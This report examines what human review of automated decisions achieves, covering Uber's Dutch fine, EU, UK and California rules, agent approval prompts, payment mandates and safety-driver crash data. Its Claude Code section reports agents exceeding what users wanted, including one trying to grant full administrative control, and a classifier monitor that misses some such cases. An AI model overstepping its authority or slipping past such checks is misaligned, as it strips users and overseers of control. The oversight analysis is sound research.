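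Uber disputes part of this. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company says it has never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. But with so few drivers, human review would have been cheap. At €30 an hour, spending an hour on each driver would have cost under €4,000 for the whole year.

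Temporary suspensions are a harder case. Uber could reasonably argue that a driver who is cheating passengers should be suspended before a reviewer reaches the file. But an honest driver loses income as soon as the software suspends them, so a review the next day comes too late to prevent that loss. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first.

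When the Dutch authority fined Uber, it found that nobody was involved in the automated blocking of drivers, so it did not have to decide whether any particular review was good enough. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* therefore goes a little too far in describing the fine as turning the authority's guidance on human intervention into enforcement. The 2023 appeal is a better precedent on nominal review. A fine this large for having no one involved also gives other companies a strong reason to add someone quickly, and they may think the cheapest reviewer is enough.

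Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in its consultation draft, draws on the AI Act's oversight rules to help define the term. PPC Land reports that the draft requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when warranted. The version published that July also requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. A reviewer who sees only a fraud score and the data behind it would not meet that standard.

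Adding a person is not practical for every decision. In a Dutch class action, a foundation alleges that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and decides who is offered each ride. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* summarises the claim, which has not been proved. If it succeeds, Uber could hardly have an employee consider every fare while passengers wait. Review by someone approving thousands of fares an hour would be nominal by design, so the company would have to change the system or find another legal justification.

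### Britain's new articles

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. Article 22A treats a significant decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

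Article 22B keeps a prohibition mainly for automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnicity. A company can still automate these decisions with the person's explicit consent, or on narrower grounds that involve a substantial public interest. Article 22C permits most other automated decisions if the company tells people about them and lets them make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result.

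In Britain, the benefit to a company of adding a reviewer therefore depends on the data it uses. An insurer that sets premiums from postcodes and driving records can automate the decision anyway, so adding a reviewer only frees it from the safeguards in Article 22C. If the insurer uses medical records, adding a reviewer may free it from the prohibition. Unfortunately, this means companies have the strongest reason to claim meaningful human involvement when a false claim could do the most damage.

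The profiling clause shares some of the SCHUFA ruling's logic, because a reviewer has less to decide when a score has already settled the outcome. But British law only requires people to consider profiling, and the Act does not list the knowledge, time or authority that a reviewer needs. Article 22D lets ministers, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on which cases count as meaningful involvement. Clear rules would help honest companies, but they would also give industry groups and unions something specific to lobby over, as the staffing ratio did in California's robotaxi bill.

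Under the British articles, some of the automated suspensions in the Dutch case could be lawful if the company had the safeguards in place. The driver would have to ask for a human to step in after losing access to the app. This protects only people who know they can ask, and in Dutch research that PPC Land cites, almost 40% of people were unaware of this right.

The EU may loosen its rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would make clear that a company may fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it. If the law allows more decisions to be made without a person, companies will have less reason to pretend that one was involved.

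### The AI Act's two uses of a person

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and elsewhere it makes human involvement part of a way to avoid its strictest rules. Article 14 places the oversight duty on the providers of high-risk systems. The duty on organisations that use these systems is less clear. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish legal commentary, notes that no provision plainly states that they must have a person oversee the system while it runs. The author calls this an essential defect, though he concludes from the Act's aims and other provisions that the duty exists.

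A company can meet the AI Act's oversight duty and still break the GDPR. For example, an employer might have someone monitor a recruitment system's overall results and stop the system if those results look odd. That person is on the loop, which the AI Act generally allows. But no human considers the individual rejections, so Article 22 of the GDPR would apply to any that significantly affect the applicant.

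The exception is the two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. If each person spots 80% of false matches and they work independently, 4% get past both. Under the rule Doctronic used in Utah, where approval from one of two physicians was enough, 36% would get through. The advantage shrinks if the second person knows what the first decided, or if both are looking at the same blurred photograph.

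Article 6(3) offers the way out. The Act lists uses that normally make a system high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. A system on the list escapes that class if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and does one of four kinds of work:

- a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications
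- improving something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
- detecting departures from past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, such as translating or indexing the documents in a file

This exemption depends on the system's intended task, like the FDA's exemption for software that advises doctors. A provider can't get it just by promising that someone will approve the output. Listed systems that profile people can't get it at all, so a tool that ranks job applicants by their likely performance stays high-risk even if a recruiter reads every CV. This largely prevents providers from avoiding the strictest rules as SCHUFA tried to under the GDPR, by arguing that someone else makes the final decision.

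The weakness is that providers assess their own systems. They must document why a system qualifies and show the assessment to authorities on request, and they risk fines for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules. But a system's actual use can differ from its intended use. Software that summarises benefit claims for an official is intended to do preparatory work. If the official has 80 claims to finish that day and reads only the summaries, whatever the software leaves out will influence the decisions.

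None of these high-risk rules applies yet. The 2026 amendments moved the start date for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) gives the same deadline for most global companies. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start to apply in August 2028.

### How California narrowed its definition

The exemption in California's automated decision rules developed over successive drafts. The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote the rules for businesses that use automated technology in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or healthcare. People are entitled to notice beforehand and to information about how the technology was used, and they can often opt out. Businesses already using such technology for these decisions must comply by 1 January 2027.

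| | Draft of November 2024 | Final rules of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Makes the decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it | Replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making |
| A score that a loan officer uses as a key factor | Covered | Not covered if the officer's involvement meets the conditions |
| What takes the technology outside the rules | Its output is not a key factor in the person's decision | The person can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision |

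The draft roughly followed the principle in the SCHUFA ruling that heavy reliance on a score brings the score within the law even if a person makes the final decision. The final rules dropped that principle, so a lender can rely heavily on a score and avoid the duties if its loan officer meets the three conditions.

Businesses had pressed hard for a narrower definition. They complained that the draft would cover ordinary software that only helps people decide, and they cited the agency's own estimate that the whole package, which also included cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, would cost $3.5 billion in its first year. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had led the campaign for the state's privacy law, voted against starting the formal process because he thought the draft was too broad. In April 2025 Governor Newsom also urged the agency in a letter to avoid rules that would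 burden innovation. The agency published the narrower definition the following month. Labour and privacy groups objected that companies could now avoid the rules by putting a person in the process.

The record shows a negotiation over how much a person's presence should count, but it doesn't show the agency trading the three conditions for anyone's support. The complaints were mainly about cost and breadth, and they did not show that loan officers or recruiters correct bad scores, so the change looks more like a response to lobbying than to evidence. A more generous explanation is that a new regulator sensibly began with decisions in which people play the smallest part.

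The three conditions are better than a bare requirement for "human involvement", and they cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. But they set no minimum time per case and don't require a business to record how often its reviewers change a result, so an outsider would struggle to tell an officer who analysed the file from one who just opened it and clicked "refuse".

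California also exempts a business that uses covered technology from having to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who understands the output and can overturn the decision. The business then pays for a reviewer only when someone appeals, which is much cheaper than reviewing every case.

Adding a reviewer does not remove an employer's other duties. California's separate rules on employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, cover even systems that only help a person decide. An employer whose recruiters properly review a hiring tool's rankings may avoid the privacy agency's notice and opt-out rules, but it is still responsible if the tool discriminates.

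## What do user approvals buy for AI agents that act by themselves?

A company that sells an AI agent mostly decides for itself when a person must step in, whereas a lender that uses software to refuse loans has to consider what the law counts as human involvement. An agent is software that can plan and carry out a series of actions towards a user's goal, such as searching the web, editing files or paying a bill. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, separates what an agent can reach through its tools from how far it decides for itself. Requiring a user's approval limits only how far the agent decides for itself. For example, an agent may be able to open every message in an email account but need permission to send a reply.

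User approvals make it easier for people to grant agents wide access. Many would hesitate to connect their files, inbox and bank card to a program that could delete, send and spend freely, but the risk seems more acceptable if the program has to ask first. The developer can then sell a useful product before anyone knows how often it makes serious mistakes. Calling this a bargain is an interpretation, because users mostly accept default settings without negotiating. Developers may just have required frequent approvals as a precaution, planning to relax them as evidence came in.

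No authority licenses agents in general, so several parties set their permissions. The developer chooses the defaults, and a business customer's security team can tighten them. For instance, when the AI company Anthropic introduced a mode with fewer approvals in March 2026, an administrator had to allow it first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Payment networks decide how agents may use cards. Supervisors in fields such as banking regulate the firms that use agents.

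### From a prompt to a standing permission

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally asked for approval before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Suppose a developer asks it to tidy up a project, and it proposes a command that deletes some old files. A prompt shows the developer the command, which they can accept or refuse. They can also choose "don't ask again", which lets similar commands run without anyone reviewing them first.

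Approvals vary in how long they last. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, which needs no approval to read files. Permission to edit them lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent. CodeBuddy can ask again if a command looks suspicious, even when the user has allowed similar ones. It also explains complicated commands in plain language, which helps users who can't read the code. But if the agent has misunderstood the task, its explanation may repeat the misunderstanding.

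Standing permissions can be much broader than users realise. A developer who is tired of approving tests might let the agent run any Python program. Such a program can also delete files or send them elsewhere, so the developer has approved those actions too.

### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Both figures exclude the many actions that users had already allowed to run without a prompt. As of June, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. About 62% had at some point chosen "don't ask again" for commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that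 mode.

In February, Anthropic had published an earlier study of how people use its agents. jc-aiwiki's summary, *Measuring agent autonomy*, reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used Claude Code at least 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes this as a move from checking each action to stepping in when something seems unusual.

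These users have moved from in the loop to on the loop without any regulator or developer requiring it. The higher interruption rate suggests that many still pay attention. But the rate doesn't measure how many mistakes they catch, and an agent that runs without approvals also gives its user more to interrupt. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces a caveat from Anthropic's study that some of the change may just reflect people adjusting the settings to their taste.

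### What a 97% acceptance rate can mean

A high acceptance rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, because a careful user would also accept 97% of commands if only 3% were bad. Like the agreement rate between Doctronic's chatbot and its physicians, the acceptance rate doesn't show how many errors got through.

Users may also have good reasons to accept quickly. Many commands are harmless or easy to undo, and a developer may prefer to check the finished code. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely than single commands. That seems plausible, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. A user who has already corrected a plan has less reason to reject its steps.

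Still, careful reading would take a lot of time. Anthropic writes that the prompts can require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. A developer who got 200 prompts a day would spend an hour and 40 minutes on approvals at 30 seconds each, but less than seven minutes at two seconds each.

Anthropic tested whether people read approval prompts by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

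The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own database is at risk. Knowing that someone was evaluating them might have made them more careful, although they didn't know what the study was measuring. Low stakes can't easily explain why they did worse in longer sessions, since the stakes were just as low at the start. Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that prompts work badly, but it did measure a detection rate, which is not mandatory under most human presence requirements.

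### What replaced the prompts

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, uses a classifier, a second AI system, to approve or block the agent's actions. Reading files and editing those inside the project usually need no check. For riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, the classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so these can't influence its decision. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first flagged.

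If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it must go back to the user. Auto mode also suspends very broad standing permissions, such as permission to run Python. An Anthropic employee once asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the classifier blocked the agent when it tried to grant full administrative control.

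Anthropic ran the classifier on the same commands it had shown the testers, and the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published figures imply the following breakdown.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. At the tester's level of attention, a person who must approve every action adds very little protection beyond what the software provides. A more attentive person could add much more, because the classifier and the tester both approved 110 dangerous commands.

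An earlier test was less favourable to auto mode. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode might be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up" some work without meaning for it to overwrite the project's shared history. Users can say what they meant more reliably than any classifier can infer it, so occasionally asking them would probably do more good than asking them hundreds of times to approve lines of code.

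Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people may choose manual approval for riskier work, so the approval prompts may not explain the difference.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, but it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani describes a similar option in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that passes the final approval to a separate reviewing agent.

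This history fits a staged trial fairly well, because Anthropic measured how many dangerous commands people and software caught before it changed the default. California's truck rules, by contrast, rely heavily on miles driven. But Anthropic chose the main tests and decided what result was good enough. It also had business reasons to drop the prompts, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Outside firms tested parts of the system, but no regulator had to agree to the change.

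### Buying with the user present or absent

A mistaken purchase can cost the user money that is hard to recover. Existing rules mostly assume that a person started the payment. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* lists American rules on correcting payment errors, card networks' liability terms and fraud detection among the systems that depend on this assumption.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an attempt to supply the missing evidence. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, supported its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The protocol uses "mandates", digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes.

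| | Human present | Human not present |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The exact purchase and payment | Limits on a future purchase, such as the item and maximum price |
| Who signs the final purchase | The user | The agent, using a key that the user's mandate names |
| What the merchant checks | That the user approved this purchase | That the purchase meets every limit |

Whether or not the user will be present for the purchase, they give approval on a screen that no language model controls, so a faulty agent can't misreport what they agreed to. If the user will be absent, the mandate they approve should expire as soon as practicable, and the agent may not use it for a second purchase unless the first was rejected. Without this limit on reuse, an agent with a mandate to spend up to $1,000 could make several purchases of $1,000 each.

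The two modes also produce different evidence in a dispute. Suppose the agent picks blue shoes when the user wanted red ones. If the user was present and approved the basket, they signed an order for blue shoes, which would probably weaken their claim to a refund. If the user was absent and the mandate specified red, comparing the mandate with the order shows that the agent made the mistake. A hurried approval can therefore leave the user worse off than no approval. The user is then a little like the operator in Elish's moral crumple zone, although a shopper usually has more time to check than a pilot in a failing aircraft.

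The first version of AP2 sets out how liability might fall in such cases, but only as a guide, and leaves each payment network to write its own contracts. According to *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (Pan, 2026), American Express has gone furthest by promising to cover mistaken purchases by agents it has verified. That gives the company a reason to check agents carefully, whereas a network that relied on users' signatures would have less to lose.

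Limits that software can check protect an absent user best. AP2 gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets for at most $1,000, as close to the main stage as possible. The merchant might find three types of seat that qualify and ask the user to come back and choose, or it might sell the cheapest. The spending limit holds either way, even if the user is no longer paying attention. But "as close as possible" is hard to verify, and a user who gets seats at the back for $900 may struggle to prove that the agent broke its instructions.

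### What financial supervisors and Singapore propose

Financial supervisors have begun to doubt that approving each act can work for agents. In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, a trade-press article, reported warnings from two officials that checking individual outputs was inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. They wanted firms to assign responsibility for the whole process instead. One official was from the Bank of England, but versions of the article differ on whether the other was from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, or Iosco, an association of securities regulators.

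Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, took a similar view in June. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech on AI and financial stability, she called it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything agents do. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient. Breeden did not propose an alternative for payments, but she listed questions for regulators and industry to settle, including how users consent to several transactions at once and who is liable for mistakes. The UK Treasury planned to consult on how payment rules should change.

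Breeden's discussion of trading shows another limit of individual approvals. If many firms' agents sell in response to the same news, each sale may look sensible to the person approving it while the market falls sharply. She raised the possibility of market-wide controls that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Someone would still need the authority to use or override these controls, but that person would be watching the whole market.

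The Financial Stability Board (FSB) proposed 12 practices for responsible use of AI in a consultation on 10 June, with a final report due in October, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the FSB's advice on oversight as shaped by the limits on how much people can review at scale. Holding a bank responsible for the whole process could work better than requiring approvals if the bank pays for errors, because it would then have a financial reason to find an effective check. If responsibility only means naming an executive on a form, it could become as nominal as the approvals it replaces.

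Singapore's framework keeps human approvals but is meant to limit their use. IMDA advises organisations to require them for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as making a payment or sending a message. An agent should also stop for approval when it behaves unusually, such as by choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. Users can add their own limits. For high-risk actions, the approver may have to write a reason before accepting or refusing, which at least makes it harder to click without thinking.

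The framework also recommends monitoring how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond, because few overrides may indicate rubber-stamping and fast responses may indicate automation bias or fatigue. Claude Code's 3% refusal rate would deserve investigation on the first measure. But setting a target for overrides could encourage staff to reject harmless actions, so these figures are most useful for deciding what to investigate.

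### California's bill on critical infrastructure

California considered a much broader approval requirement for state agencies that use AI to run critical infrastructure, such as transport, energy and water systems. The first text of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 833 declared an intention to prohibit AI from making or carrying out plans for such infrastructure, according to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025). Later versions allowed AI if a person monitored it in real time and approved every plan or action beforehand. McNerney's office described this as "putting a human in the loop" in *Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*.

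In July 2025 McNerney agreed to a wide exception. If an agency's own oversight staff decided that prior approval would substantially disrupt the system, they could review its actions periodically instead. Some exception was necessary because the state's transport department, for example, uses AI to adjust traffic lights to the traffic, which would be little use if someone had to approve each change. But the bill set no minimum frequency for the reviews, and the agency that wanted to avoid the work would decide whether the exception applied.

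McNerney also removed a duty to report serious AI incidents. These reports would have described how well human oversight had detected or prevented each incident, so they could have helped show whether the approvals were useful. Industry groups had opposed the reporting on confidentiality grounds, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), an analysis for legislators, notes that removing it seemed to resolve their main concern. The human approval requirement survived, perhaps because it applied to state agencies and put little burden on the companies. The analysis also cites possible conflicts with other bills and doesn't record any promise by the industry in return, so this may not have been a bargain, though it looks like one.

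The approvals would have been expensive for the state. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 833* (2025) estimated that oversight, assessments and reports might cost agencies a total of tens of millions of dollars a year. The emergency services office alone expected to need six full-time staff, at $4.6 million in the first year and $2.6 million a year after that.

The Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 833 by 37 votes to none, but the Assembly's appropriations committee held the bill on 13 August 2026. CSAC's *Legislative Update*, from the association of California's counties, described bills that failed to advance at that month's hearings as "effectively dead". Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026) gives no reason for holding the bill. At the same hearing, the committee advanced SB 947, McNerney's bill requiring human review of some algorithmic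 decisions about workers, so it probably objected to the cost or design of SB 833 more than to human review in general.

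## Do the people who are required to be there catch the errors?

Few regulators measure how many errors human overseers catch, and California's SB 833 no longer includes the incident reports that might have helped, so most of the evidence comes from crash investigations, experiments and office records. Detection rates vary widely. Waymo estimates that its safety drivers avoided nearly nine in ten of the collisions they had a chance to prevent. The testers Anthropic hired refused about one in seven of the dangerous commands they saw.

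Much of this research used AI from before 2025, so its findings about the AI are out of date. It is a better guide to how people behave, because human attention spans have not improved since then.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

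The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time the classification changed, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to then delay braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and the car alerted the operator only when that second ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

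The design therefore relied on Vasquez to notice the danger unaided. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. But for 34% of the time the car was moving, Vasquez had been looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began six seconds before the crash and lasted five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

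The backup driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said that this phone was on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

The operator's record makes it harder to blame one bad employee. She had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had never reprimanded her, and had given her an award for her work in late 2017. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 other operators breaking its phone rules, even though supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Its cars had covered that route about 50,000 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system seldom fails, so the operator's job gets harder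 as the software improves.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. The company then moved the logging to a tablet and cut the crew to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator had more to do and no colleague to notice lapses. A second person busy with a laptop might not have seen Herzberg either, but an operator is less likely to watch television with a colleague in the next seat. When testing resumed, Uber went back to two operators, added a camera that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds, and limited each person to four hours a shift in the driver's seat.

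Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its standard system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. For this hazard, Volvo's system might well have done more good than the person Uber relied on instead.

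The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak supervision, poor risk assessment and lack of safeguards against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that, without a second employee in the car, a crash had been only a matter of time.

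This is close to what Elish meant by a moral crumple zone, though Vasquez had more control than the pilots of Air France 447 and could probably have prevented the death by looking up. Uber chose the crew size, the braking delay and the level of supervision, yet only Vasquez was prosecuted.

### How often safety drivers succeed

One crash can't provide a detection rate, because nobody investigates the cases where the operator brakes in time. Waymo tried to count those too. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that the company's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators, plus 65,000 driverless miles. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done if left alone and, where necessary, how other road users would have reacted.

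| Type of contact | Happened | Avoided by an operator, according to simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| All others | 4 | 27 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

In all 14 real rear-end collisions, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, and an operator can do little about that. Operators avoided at least 27 of the 31 other contacts, or 87%. Most of the contacts were minor, and Waymo expected none, real or simulated, to cause severe injuries.

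The figure depends on the company's own model of how people drive, and small changes in the reaction time it assumes can turn a near miss into a collision. Still, it is the best evidence that safety drivers can do the job. They needed to step in very rarely, avoiding one contact for every 210,000 miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is about 8,400 hours of driving, or four years of full-time work for one person.

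Part of the explanation may be that a driver can be overcautious without doing much harm. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the switches to manual control avoided a contact. Many of the others were routine, but even an operator who brakes unnecessarily for a cyclist loses only a few seconds, while a reviewer who rejects a sound loan application does more damage.

### Robotaxis with and without a person aboard

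Crash records don't reliably show what the person contributes, because companies remove people when the software has improved, and often run the unstaffed vehicles on different streets.

Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared crash rates only within San Francisco, excluding freeways, to keep location constant. Autonomous cars with safety drivers had almost the same crash rate per mile as Uber's human drivers. Waymo's driverless cars had a lower rate and Cruise's a higher one. The data are from 2023 and earlier, and Chen and Shladover warned that the samples were too small to settle whether the automated cars were safer than people. Still, the gap between the two companies suggests that software quality can matter more than whether someone is aboard.

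A larger study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars between 2021 and 2024. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. But the study included no Waymo cars with monitors.

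Tesla's service in Austin has run both ways.

| Service | Person aboard | Reported crashes | Miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, first months | Monitor | 4 | 250,000 | 62,500 |
| Tesla, January to September 2026 | None | 24 | Nearly 2 million | About 83,000 |
| Waymo, national total | None | 1,267 | 125 million | 98,600 |

The first and last rows come from TechSpot. The middle row comes from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla that uses the company's reports to the federal government. In these figures, Tesla's cars crashed less often after the monitors were removed, but the monitored cars had only four crashes in this sample, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 24,000 miles to one per 229,000. Motorhead counts 19 crashes with monitors in total but doesn't give the mileage, so the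 larger sample can't narrow the range.

These totals also include crashes that no monitor could have prevented. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, points out that both incidents Tesla reported in the month to mid-July 2026 involved a human driver hitting a stationary robotaxi. Tesla's monitors also sat in the passenger seat, so even a good comparison would be weak evidence about a safety driver with a wheel and a brake pedal. Tesla has not published how often the monitors stepped in. A fair test would assign monitors at random to cars running the same software on the same roads.

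People can also cause crashes when they step in. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote driver was controlling the Tesla. In four of them, the car had already stopped or couldn't proceed by itself, so the remote drivers were getting the difficult cases. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes a crash with a remote driver in control.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

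Waymo's remote assistants don't steer the cars, but their answers can turn a car's correct decision into a wrong one. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

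This account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary release that confirms what Senator Markey's office had reported. It adds that the assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so the error can't be blamed on Waymo's staff in the Philippines. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the stopped bus, and nobody was hurt.

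The software had also made mistakes around school buses. A month earlier, Waymo had announced a recall to update 3,067 cars after reports that they were passing stopped buses. But this time the car would have done better to keep waiting. One wrong answer can't show how reliable the assistants are in general. To judge that, we would need to know how many questions they answer and what share they get right.

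### Reviewing a machine's advice

A reviewer at a desk usually has more time than a driver and can examine the same evidence as the machine. Experiments suggest that such reviewers still often miss the machine's errors.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a rating supposedly made by an AI. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

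| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists corrected more than twice the share of bad suggestions that the least experienced did, but even they got more than half of those cases wrong. The EDPS concludes that software should display its confidence level and that radiologists need training in its limits. The experiment may exaggerate the problem because no patient was at risk. It may also understate it, because three in ten suggestions were wrong, and radiologists who see errors that often have more reason to stay suspicious than those using a good commercial product.

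In a larger experiment from the same year, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians made the right diagnosis 73% of the time unaided. Advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and explanations showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the AI did not significantly help.

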